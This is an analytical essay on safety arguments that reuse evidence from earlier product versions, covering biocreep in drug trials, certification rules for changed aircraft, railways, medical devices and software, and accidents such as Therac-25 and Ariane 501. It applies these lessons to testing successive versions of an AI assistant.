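D'Agostino and colleagues think biocreep is a real possibility but easy to address by always using the best available drug as the control. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of trials to find out when biocreep happens. Each chain began with a trial in which patients on placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, with 500 patients in each arm. A new drug was approved if its trial showed, with 95% confidence, that it kept at least half of the current standard's effect. If its estimated effect was also larger than the standard's,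 it became the new standard.

The researchers ran 1,000 chains for each combination of settings and counted those that approved an ineffective drug (a ratio of 1.10 or less instead of 1.5) or a harmful one (below 1). They tried nine populations of candidate drugs, which differed in average quality and in how much the drugs varied. The table gives the highest rate among the nine populations, for trials that stopped after 100 bad outcomes.

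| Setting | Chains that approved an ineffective drug | Chains that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can respond varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and new drugs are on average as good as the current standard or slightly worse | 23.3% | 18.8% |
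| As in the previous row, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the standard's effect | 44.0% | 35.9% |

Drift was rare when each drug's effect stayed constant. In six of the nine populations, fewer than 1% of chains led to approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials reduced the highest rate to 1%. Drift became a problem when the effect changed between trials. If few patients in a trial can respond to this type of drug, the old and new drugs produce similar results because neither does much. The new drug then passes and is credited with benefits that the old one showed in a different group of patients.

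The same can happen with an AI model. If the company's refusal test consists of old attack prompts that every recent model refuses, versions 3.9 and 3.10 will get the same score however much they differ. Careless testing has a similar effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients end up taking the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. In a hacking test, a software fault that makes half the exercises unsolvable would halve the measured gap between two versions.

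The fourth row of the table is probably the closest match to product versions, because a developer builds each release from the current one. But it also assumes small trials and a shrinking group of responsive patients, so its figures are a poor guide to how often software drifts.

In one setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined, 19 of 1,000 chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug. In those 19, the first trial's estimate of the original drug's ratio averaged about 1.9, compared with about 1.7 in the other chains and a true value of no more than 1.5. The first ineffective drug typically appeared around the ninth trial. An overestimate at the start makes every later drug look better than it is, so a mistake in assessing version 3 could mislead the board for years.

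Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that the choice of control made little difference when effects were constant. Chains that always used the drug with the best estimated effect as the control did about as badly as chains that used whichever control made it easiest for a useless drug to pass. This weakens D'Agostino and colleagues' remedy, because researchers can only choose the drug that appears best.

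*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) was less reassuring than earlier work. It counted it as harm when a new drug lost too much of the standard drug's effect, as with a weaker antibiotic for pneumonia. By that measure, the risk of bio-creep could be high even when effects were constant, and the choice of control did contribute to it. A safety board should use this stricter measure, because a model that keeps only half of its predecessor's protection is a failure even if it is safer than a model with no safeguards.

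Records of real drugs show less drift than these worst cases. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, examined 18 drugs the FDA had approved on non-inferiority evidence and found no sign of biocreep. FDA officials told the auditors that later trials would most likely keep the old control unless the newer drug had proved superior, which would keep the baseline fixed. The auditors reviewed the design of the trials and did not measure whether the drugs had become less effective.

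Medical devices may be more exposed to this drift. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* describes trials of coronary stents and implantable valves that often allowed a risk more than 1.5 times that of the control, and warns of biocreep if each generation is compared only with the previous one. If each generation had 1.5 times the risk of the one before, the fourth successor would have about five times the original risk.

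### Most changes are meant to be improvements

These calculations mostly estimate how bad drift could get, but developers usually try to improve their products. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, found that new treatments were slightly better than the old ones on average across 63 registered trials. In one of Everson-Stewart and Emerson's settings with constant effects, the standard drug's median ratio was still 1.5 after all eleven trials, though the ratio had fallen below 1.3 in about 5% of chains.

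Testing removes some, but not all, of the candidates that are worse than the standard. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) simulated which drugs would be approved under the tolerances and sample sizes of 174 real trials. If 69% of candidate drugs were worse than the standard, an average of 52% of the approved drugs would be too. If half the candidates were worse, the figure was 36%. The 69% is an assumption, and Beryl and Vach's results suggest that it may be too high.

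When versions improve, a fixed baseline can protect less than a rolling one. Suppose version 3 refuses 90% of harmful requests and version 3.5 refuses 98%. With a tolerance of 2 points, a fixed baseline would let version 3.6 fall to 88%, while a rolling baseline would require 96%. The company can avoid this by comparing each release with both version 3 and the best version since. But the best score is usually partly luck. If ten equally good versions take a test whose scores vary by about 1 point, the top score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Retesting that version alongside the new one removes most of this error.

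Changes that customers see as improvements can also increase risk. A drug company wants each new drug to work, which is largely what the regulator wants too. But an AI company that trains each release to program better is also likely to make it better at cyberattacks. Each release then tends to raise the same risk, so losses in safety are likely to add up instead of cancelling out.

### What each remedy costs and misses

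| Remedy | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Keeping version 3 available and testing it beside every release | Hazards that version 3 could not have, and a slide from a better version back to version 3's level |
| Budget for total change | Little, once somebody has chosen a unit and a limit | Changes that the unit doesn't count |
| Full reassessment every few releases | Three months of work each time | Problems that begin between assessments |
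| Expiry date | Repeated work on products that haven't changed | Many quick changes before the date |

A fixed baseline is cheaper for software than for drugs. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* points out that researchers risk biocreep when they shorten a course of treatment step by step, each time using the last accepted length as the control. They can avoid this by testing all the lengths in one trial. Doing the same with ten generations of a drug would be very expensive, but a company that has saved the weights of all its models can run them through the same new test in the same week, so it no longer has to rely on scores from an outdated test. The terminal is harder to compare across versions, because version 3 never had one. The company could give version 3 a terminal for the test, but that would be a new system with no record of use.

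Buhl and colleagues' buffer for expected gains and extra training compute is a budget for total change. It is easy to run because somebody only has to add up the changes. The aviation rules for changed products also require applicants to consider earlier design changes along with the new one. The weakness of such a budget is the unit used to measure change. Adding a terminal, the riskiest change in version 3.1, takes almost no training compute, so it would barely count against the compute part of the budget. A large training run that made the model safer would use up the budget and trigger a new assessment that the board may not need.

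Full reassessment is the only remedy that restores the engineers' belief to its starting level. Reassessing every third release instead of every release would cut the time the company spends on assessments from three months in every five to three months in every fifteen. The two releases in between would be at most two steps from an assessed version, with a guaranteed belief of at least 0.75 and a loss of at most 4 points. The board still has to judge each reassessment against an absolute limit. If it only asks whether version 3.3 is about as good as version 3 was, and then makes version 3.3 the new baseline, drift continues in larger steps.

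Under a schedule of reassessments, a company that misses a deadline can keep selling its model. An approval with an expiry date ends unless the company renews it, so delay hurts the company instead of its users. An expiry date also applies to a model that has not changed, which is useful because attackers keep finding new ways around refusals. But a company that updates its model weekly can make about fifty changes before a one-year approval expires, so it would also need a fixed baseline or a budget for cumulative change.

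## Certification rules for changed products

Regulators of trains, aircraft, medical devices and safety-critical software have dealt with chains of changed products for decades. Their rules answer some of the eight questions for a carry-over argument in detail and leave others to the applicant's judgment.

### Railways

In the European Union, anyone who changes a railway system has to follow Implementing Regulation 402/2013, which sets a common method for assessing risk. The proposer, usually a train operator, track owner or manufacturer, first decides whether a change that affects safety is significant. The criteria are how bad a failure could credibly be, how novel and complex the change is, whether anyone can monitor it afterwards, and whether the railway could undo it. The proposer must also consider "additionality", meaning recent safety-related changes to the same system that nobody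 judged significant at the time. This guards against small changes adding up to a significant one, although the proposer is assessing its own work.

For a significant change, the proposer lists the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, estimate the risk explicitly, or compare the system with a reference system. A reference system must meet four conditions:

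- It has proved in use that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will take place.
- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- It operates under similar conditions.
- Its environment is similar.

The first condition covers two of the eight questions. A signalling system from 1985 might have a spotless safety record but not qualify as a baseline, because the national authority would no longer approve it.

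If the reference system qualifies, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable, and the proposer can take the safety requirements for those hazards from the reference system's analysis or safety record. Where the new system deviates from the reference, the proposer has to show that it is at least as safe, using another reference system or one of the other two methods. If the proposer can't show this, it must add safety measures. Under such a rule, the company with the AI assistant could use version 3 as a reference for the biology hazard, but it would have to estimate the risk of damage to users' files directly.

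The regulation doesn't define "similar". If a change is significant, an independent assessment body reviews how the proposer applied the method and what the proposer concluded. The earlier decision that a change is not significant is a weaker point, because the proposer makes it by expert judgement and only has to document it.

### Aircraft: which standards apply to the change

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate and meet the latest standards even to offer a different engine. This was not a great burden while the standards changed little, but when they began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor relaxed the rule and required a new certificate only for extensive design changes.

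Until 2000, an applicant could usually choose between the standards on the old certificate and the current ones. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) describes how manufacturers kept making products for decades, amending the original certificate with each change. Every model might "differ little from its immediate predecessor", yet the latest could differ considerably from the first without ever having to meet recent standards.

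The FAA reversed the default. Under eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, the current text of the rule, an applicant must show that the change and every area it affects meet the standards in force on the date of application. The applicant may use older standards, though none older than those on the existing certificate, in three situations:

1. The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
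2. The FAA finds that the change does not affect the area in question.
3. The FAA finds that meeting the newer standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

In 2000 the FAA gave two reasons for not requiring areas unaffected by a change to meet newer standards. Updating them could be unreasonably expensive, and redesigning a part that engineers understand well could make the aircraft less safe by introducing unforeseen problems. The agency saw little sense in changing a design with a good service record merely to satisfy a newer standard. But a good record does not justify keeping the design if the FAA wrote the new standard to correct a deficiency in it, or if the service experience is not relevant to what the standard covers. The same two exceptions could apply to any argument that a new version is safe because it resembles an accepted one.

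A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. For other changes, the FAA must consider each one together with "all previous relevant design changes" and all related revisions to the standards. The rule therefore requires the FAA to look for cumulative change, but sets no numerical limit on it.

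An advisory committee has tried to make these terms more precise. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to review its rules on changed products, and in 2024 the agency set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee. The committee's second report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), gives examples for each automatic trigger. Converting an airliner from carrying passengers to carrying cargo changes its general configuration. Making the whole wing from composite material instead of metal changes its principles of construction. The assumptions used in the original certification are no longer valid when a manufacturer pressurises a cabin, replaces mechanical controls with electronic ones or reduces the minimum crew.

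By this standard, the terminal alone would make version 3.1 a significant change, even if the weights barely moved, because the original assessors assumed that the model could only write text.

### How far a change reaches

An applicant who has made a significant change still has to work out which areas it affects. The FAA committee proposes sorting every component, function and characteristic into four categories:

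| Category | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Directly affected | The applicant changed it on purpose | New demonstration that it meets the standards |
| Indirectly affected | Nobody changed it, but the conditions it works under are different | New demonstration |
| Undetermined | The effect is unclear | Investigate until it fits one of the other categories |
| Unaffected | The conditions are the same as before | The old demonstration remains valid |

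Suppose a manufacturer fits a new wing to an existing aircraft. The wing is directly affected, and the part of the fuselage that holds it is indirectly affected because it carries different loads. Whether the change affects the fuselage further forward and aft is undetermined. Engineers could find out by measuring strain along the fuselage in flight and comparing the results with data from the old aircraft. If the strain in the aft fuselage is identical, they have found the edge of the affected area; otherwise, they have to extend the area and measure again.

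An undetermined area counts as affected if the applicant doesn't investigate it or if the investigation is inconclusive. The committee admits that in many complex systems, proving that conditions are unchanged would mean more or less repeating the whole demonstration, and those areas also count as affected by default.

This default would be harsh for AI models. After several weeks of post-training, nobody can trace how the new weights changed the behaviour of version 3.1, so the company would have to treat refusals, honesty and almost everything else as affected until it had evidence to the contrary. It could still use old evidence, because the committee treats whether an area is affected and whether old data can satisfy the new demonstration as separate questions. If an earlier test loaded a part well beyond anything the new wing will impose, the applicant may cite that test, but the part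 stays on the list of affected areas and the applicant still has to argue that the old test is sufficient.

The committee reached this position after regulators objected to its first report, which had let applicants consider how practical a new demonstration would be while they were still working out which areas the change affected. The International Authorities Working Group, in which the FAA and other aviation regulators review the rule, said that applicants should first find everything the change affects and only then ask to be excused from part of the work. Companies that choose a subset of tests for a new AI version face the same temptation to mix the two steps, since it is easy to conclude that a model's hacking skill hasn't changed when the hacking tests are the slowest to run.

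### Aircraft: when a changed design needs a new certificate

Under a separate rule, § 21.19, a manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if its change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The whole aircraft then has to meet current standards, including the unchanged parts. FAA guidance treats a change as substantial when most of the existing evidence no longer applies to the product.

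FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) found that this guidance had led to inconsistent decisions, and that people sometimes forgot to consider § 21.19 at all. It proposed a more objective test. For large transport aircraft, a change or an accumulation of changes would be substantial if it met at least three of these five criteria:

1. A different main physical configuration or overall construction, such as engines moved from the tail to the wings.
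2. A large change to the airframe, such as a fuselage more than 40% longer, a wing more than 30% bigger or a sweep angle that differs by more than 5°.
3. Accumulated changes to critical systems that extensively alter the overall architecture or the way the crew interacts with the aircraft.
4. Engines that work on a different principle.
5. A change of more than 45% in thrust or maximum take-off weight.

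The FAA committee rejected a simple limit on thrust or weight because products differ so much. The J-3 Piper Cub, a small propeller aircraft, gained 188% in thrust under a single certificate. The weight and thrust of the Cessna 560XL, a business jet, grew by up to 87% over the original model, while Airbus's single-aisle airliners grew by about 30%. According to the committee's first report, none of them needed a substantially complete investigation. This is partly an argument from precedent, since it assumes the regulators' past decisions were correct. A better argument, based on engineering, is that more thrust alone affects performance, handling and structural loads but leaves most of the old evidence valid.

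The three-out-of-five test can still be lenient. An airliner with twice the original weight and a fuselage 60% longer would meet only two of the criteria. The committee would probably reply that nobody could build such an aircraft without changing its systems or engines enough to meet a third.

### The reference type design

The most contested proposal would change which design a new model is compared with. The industry had applied § 21.19 much as it applied § 21.101, comparing a new model with the one the applicant wanted to change. The regulators' working group held that this was not the original intent, and wanted manufacturers to compare the new model with a reference type design, either the original design or a later one that had been through a complete investigation.

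This replaces a rolling baseline with a fixed one. Under the wording recommended in the FAA committee's addendum, the applicant would also measure the extent of "the difference between the resulting product" and the reference type design, instead of the extent of the proposed change, as in the present § 21.19. A large total difference would then count even if the final change was small.

The ordinary baseline would remain, but only for deciding whether a change is significant. Even then, the FAA committee would make applicants include earlier changes made since the relevant standards were last updated. In its example, a manufacturer lengthens an aircraft and raises its maximum weight by 9%, then updates the cockpit displays, then raises the weight by another 10%. The new model's baseline is the version with the updated displays. But nobody has updated the standards for loads and structure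 since the original model, so the applicant has to assess an increase of 19% (almost 20% when compounded). The threshold for a significant increase has traditionally been about 10%.

The count restarts for an area of the aircraft whenever that area meets the latest standards, so an aircraft can have a recent reference point for its avionics and a much older one for its wings. An AI company could copy this by recording which version it last assessed in full for each hazard.

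The committee repeatedly wrote in its reports that it did not generally favour the reference type design, and it drafted recommendations only on the assumption that regulators would adopt the idea. Many existing aircraft may already be near or past the threshold for a substantial change when measured from the original design, and a single reference point could make further development uneconomic. The committee therefore asked for several reference designs on one certificate, so that a manufacturer could fully certify a later model and measure further changes from it.

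The committee and the regulators then disagreed about what counts as fully certified. In 2024 the committee wanted to let a new reference design meet some older standards if it achieved the safety objectives of the newer ones. The regulators insisted on one set of standards for the whole aircraft, without exceptions. In 2026 the committee accepted this in exchange for fixing the date of those standards. If a manufacturer applies in February 2023 and the project overruns, the changed areas may have to meet the standards of February 2025, but the aircraft can still become a reference design by meeting the 2023 standards throughout. In another committee example, a model did not qualify because its fire-protection and cargo-compartment features met older rules. The manufacturer fixed those features in two later changes, and the improved model qualified.

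The recommended exceptions to the new limit cover changes that correct unsafe conditions, changes needed to meet noise, emissions or fuel-efficiency rules, special-purpose versions such as firefighting aircraft, applications made within five years of the new rule, and any other change the FAA finds acceptable. Products already past the threshold could still grow by up to another 10% in characteristics such as weight, thrust and wing area.

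The 2026 wording also opens a gap, because it applies only to significant changes, while the 2024 wording applied to anyone proposing a major change. Suppose an airliner already meets two of the five criteria and weighs 44% more than the reference design, and another 2% would make it meet the third. Under the 2024 wording, the manufacturer might need a new certificate. Under the 2026 wording, it would need one only if the last step were significant by itself, which it probably wouldn't be if a recent update had restarted the count for weight. The committee also recommends that revisions to the standards no longer influence whether a change is significant. The FAA would then have less reason to notice that a baseline had fallen far behind current expectations.

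Nobody voted against either report. In 2024, 12 of the 25 voting members agreed without comment, 11 agreed with comments and two did not submit a ballot. In 2026, 16 of the 23 agreed without comment, six agreed with comments and one did not submit a ballot. Boeing agreed with comments both times. The FAA asked the committee in its charter to document dissent, but the voting members were all manufacturers, companies that modify aircraft, or their trade associations. Regulators attended as observers, so the votes could not reflect the main disagreement, which was between industry and the authorities.

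In comments included in the first report, Textron Aviation complained that the text kept changing in the last days before the vote, leaving members too little time to review it. The Aircraft Electronics Association's member thought it odd to count an autopilot or automatic landing system towards a substantial change. Embraer expected the outcome to be complicated and asked for thorough training for everyone involved.

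These proposals are advice, since the committee's charter gives it no power to change the rules. The addendum describes what to do "if the FAA proceeds" with reference type designs. The FAA responded to the 2024 report in July 2025 by asking for clearer definitions, and the committee submitted the addendum in response a year later. On 17 August 2026, about six weeks after that submission, the eCFR text of § 21.101 still dated from February 2024 and contained none of the proposals.

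### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical devices of moderate risk through a procedure known as 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, the predicate. FDA reviewers go through these steps:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? It may be a device sold before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved to a lower risk class, or one that the FDA itself cleared through 510(k).
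2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the devices are not equivalent.
5. Are the methods for evaluating the differences acceptable, and do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

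The first step concerns the predicate's legal status and has little to do with safety. A manufacturer cannot use a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded, but it can use one that its maker withdrew voluntarily. In draft guidance from September 2023, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, but did not require this.

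A cleared device can become the predicate for the next one, so the procedure allows long chains. If reviewers apply "same intended use" strictly, every device in a chain has the same intended use as the first. "Raises no different questions" may hold between each device and its predicate but not between the first device and the last, because small differences can add up, as they can with "similar enough". The FDA forbids a manufacturer to take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another, but a company could get much the same result through an intermediate device.

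A manufacturer that changes an FDA-cleared device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and otherwise only has to record it. Under 2017 FDA guidance, the manufacturer should compare the changed device with the version in its most recent clearance and count the cumulative effect of all changes since then. The baseline therefore stays fixed until the next clearance, when the newly cleared version replaces it, even though that clearance may itself rest on a comparison.

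Version 3.1 would probably fail at the fourth step because of its terminal. The company would then have to use a different procedure, which requires its own evidence, but the failure would not make the version unsafe.

### Software with a service record

Standards for safety-critical software give the most exact conditions for reusing an operating record. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, calls a component "proven in use" if its record shows that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for its intended use. The record must belong to a specific configuration of the component, and the component's functions must be clearly restricted and specified. The earlier conditions of use, including the environment, the interfaces, the operating system and the people who work with the component, must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Engineers must analyse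 and test the effect of any difference. Operation counts towards the record only if people reliably detected and reported failures.

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, similarly requires the manufacturer to identify changes to the component and its surroundings and show that they do not undermine the record. Both standards give numbers for high-risk functions, which IEC 61508 puts in an advisory annex that covers software. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and ISO 26262 has four levels from A to D.

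| Standard and level | Highest failure rate allowed per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 95% |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 95% |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 95% |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 95% |
| ISO 26262, level A | 1 in 10 million | 12 million | 70% |
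| ISO 26262, levels B and C | 1 in 100 million | 120 million | 70% |
| ISO 26262, level D | 1 in 1 billion | 1.2 billion | 70% |

The IEC figures follow from the 3/T rule. The ISO figures use the same formula with a confidence of 70%, which replaces the 3 with ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. A component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would therefore have a 30% chance of running for the required time without a failure. At 95% confidence, level D would require 3 billion hours. Carmakers can reach such totals because they sell so many cars. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year accumulate 1.2 billion hours in three years. But ISO 26262 counts only incidents reported to the manufacturer, so faults that drivers ignore are missing from the record.

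Popular AI products accumulate operating hours even faster. If a million people used version 3 for an hour a day, five months would give 150 million hours, enough to meet the operating-hours condition for IEC level 3. The product would still fail the other conditions, because nobody can restrict and specify what a general chat assistant does, most harmful answers go unreported, and the record covers only version 3's weights.

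DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, sets no threshold in hours. Developers who want to reuse software have to analyse what is new, which may be the code, the aircraft, the processor, the compiler or the severity of a possible failure. If software written for a minor function moves to one where a failure could be catastrophic, they have to supply the verification that the minor function did not require. Developers can also offer service history as evidence, if they agree with the certification authority on how much is enough. They need to show that the software was under strict version control, that they know of every change during the service period, that the old and new environments are alike and that people reported problems reliably. DO-178C states that the probabilistic models of software reliability available when it was written did not inspire enough confidence for this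 purpose.

### The rules against the eight questions

The table shows how far each set of rules requires an applicant to answer the eight questions. It covers the rules in force and leaves out the committee's proposals.

| Question | EU railways | US aviation | 510(k) | IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the baseline's acceptance sound? | Yes, proven in use | Partly, through service history | No, legal status only | Yes, through the failure record | Partly, through problem reports |
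| Would a board accept the baseline today? | Yes | Only for areas the change affects | No | Partly, the record must meet the new use's target | Partly, if the stakes are higher |
| What changed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could the change affect this hazard? | Yes, for each hazard | Yes, for each area | Yes, "different questions" | Yes, impact analysis | Yes, impact analysis |
| Is the use the same? | Yes | Yes, through the certification assumptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
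| Could the old tests detect the change? | No | No | Partly, reviewers check the test methods | Partly, failures had to be detectable in service | Partly, as for IEC 61508 |
| What counts against the comparison? | No | No | No | No | No |
| How far is the baseline from the last full assessment? | Partly, recent minor changes | Partly, previous relevant changes | Only for a maker's own changes since clearance | No | No |

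No rule requires the applicant to look for evidence against the comparison. Reviewers may look for it themselves, but a manufacturer seeking 510(k) clearance can choose the predicate device that suits it best and ignore similar devices with bad records. A short added rule would fix this by requiring the applicant to find the most similar case that suggests the product is unsafe, and respond to it.

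Certification rules only partly address whether old tests can reveal problems in a changed product. Rules for service records cover whether people would have noticed failures, and the FDA considers whether the test methods suit the differences between products. But nobody has to show that a test would have given a different result if the change had made the product worse. This omission is understandable for a bracket or a pump, because engineers usually know what a test responds to. It matters more for an AI model, where a matching score is often the main evidence of similarity.

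European railway rules have no reference type design, but they have another safeguard against long chains of comparisons. A reference system may itself have been approved by comparison with an earlier one, and the regulation doesn't limit the number of earlier comparisons. However, each reference system must still qualify for approval today, so a new comparison cannot rely on a system that the authority would now reject. This safeguard is only as good as the authority's current criteria, and it doesn't work if the authority has none.

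## Accidents in which old evidence was reused

An older product's clean safety record may depend on a condition that nobody wrote down and that the new product does not meet. Investigators found this in four well-documented cases involving a radiotherapy machine, a rocket, a military patrol aircraft and an airliner.

| | Therac-25 | Ariane 5 flight 501 | Nimrod XV230 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
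| Baseline | Two earlier Therac machines | The Ariane 4 rocket | The Nimrod fleet's own past flying | The previous 737 generation, and a tanker based on the 767 |
| Similarity claimed | Much of the same software | Nearly identical guidance unit | Same aircraft, decades of service | Same handling, same pilot reactions |
| Difference that mattered | Fewer independent hardware interlocks | Horizontal speed built up five times faster | Refuelling in flight, and hot ducts near the fuel | A new automatic function that relied on one old sensor |
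| Test that could have shown it | Counting how often the old interlocks tripped | Feeding the unit simulated Ariane 5 flight data | Tracing where fuel goes when a tank overflows | Failing the sensor on ordinary crews in a simulator |
| Question left unasked | Could the old record reveal this fault? | Is the use the same? | What has changed since the record began? | Could the change affect this hazard? |

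### Therac-25

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, so a patient could receive a huge overdose if the strong beam came on with no target in its path. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987.

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) traced parts of the Therac-25's software to two older machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings didn't match. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not carry all of this hardware over to the Therac-25 and relied more on software instead.

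At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electron within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the magnets and missed the correction, so the machine delivered a beam of X-ray strength without the target in place. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same fault in his Therac-20. New students who edited the settings in unusual ways had been blowing its fuses, sometimes three times a week. The hardware cut the beam, so none of these faults had led to an overdose.

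The Therac-20's clean record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together. Each blown fuse was a software failure that hospital staff dismissed as a nuisance. If AECL had collected reports of blown fuses and asked why they blew, it would have had a test of the software on its own for almost no money. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained any Therac-20 routines.

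Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that AECL's first safety analysis left out the software, although the machine relied on software for nearly all of its safety. Leveson and Turner found that the analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no justification for the number.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the malfunction. They suspected a switch that sensed the position of the machine's turntable, modified it, and claimed that the new design was safer by at least five orders of magnitude. AECL could not know how much safer the modified machine was, because it did not know why the old one had failed. Leveson and Turner report that the machine in Yakima, Washington, received this modification in September. In December a woman treated on it developed a striped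 reddening of the skin, and nobody acknowledged that the machine had malfunctioned until investigators understood the later accidents.

Engineers today could repeat the mistake even if they keep the interlocks. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. If a new version of a machine put its backup under software control, a list of safeguards would look the same for both versions, even though the backup was no longer independent.

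### Ariane 5 flight 501

Coding faults like the one at Tyler are unusual. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as failing to account for an environment the system will operate in. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, failed because of this kind of error.

The rocket measured its position and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit whose design was practically the same as one flying on Ariane 4, especially in its software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

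1. Before launch, a function in the unit's software aligns it with gravity and north. On Ariane 4 this function kept running into the flight, so that after a late hold the launch team could restart the countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team had used this feature once, in 1989.
2. Ariane 5 has a different launch sequence and doesn't need the feature. The engineers kept it "for commonality reasons".
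3. During flight, the function calculates a number related to horizontal velocity and converts it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
4. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. The number passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.
5. The specification said that the processor should shut down after any error of this kind. The backup unit had already shut down a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran the same software.
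6. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket broke up.

The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal velocity variable on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone checked the variable against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The reasoning was also buried in so much documentation that an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

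The unit's supplier had tested it for environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but not with the new flight path. Engineers could have tested it on that path by putting it on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. They had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified. The other reasons were technical, for example that the test signals would not be precise enough to check the navigation software.

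The board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but objected that a system test also has to check that the parts work together in the new application, and that it would have been better to give up some precision for that. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with trajectory data from the flight, and it failed in the same way.

The past record of unchanged code still applies only if the code's inputs stay within the range they had before. The team's decision to leave working software alone was understandable, and the FAA's rules make a similar allowance for the unaffected parts of a changed aircraft. But the team could have kept the code and still tested it on the new trajectory.

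### Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod for decades and modified it along the way. The aircraft's safety case relied on the fleet's own history, and the reuse did not involve transferring a part from one product to another.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe. His official review, published in 2009, considered an overflow during refuelling the most likely source of the fuel and a leaking coupling a realistic possibility, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

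BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared the safety case in 2004–5, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case used past leak rates to assess the fire hazard, as Yuan and Kelly noted when they proposed their Modification Question. One problem is that a leak causes a fire only if the fuel reaches something hot, and leak rates don't measure how likely that is. Modifications had added another hot-air duct to the aircraft, so leaks could have become more dangerous without becoming more common.

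The second problem is that an average over the whole fleet can hide a dangerous minority of flights. Suppose that 2% of flying hours involve refuelling in the air and that fuel escapes 50 times as often during those hours. The fleet's overall rate would only about double (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98), and "improbable" would probably still be the right label. The analysts would have had to separate the flights with refuelling from those without to see the difference. They could also have traced where fuel would run on the aircraft if a tank overflowed, without any new flying.

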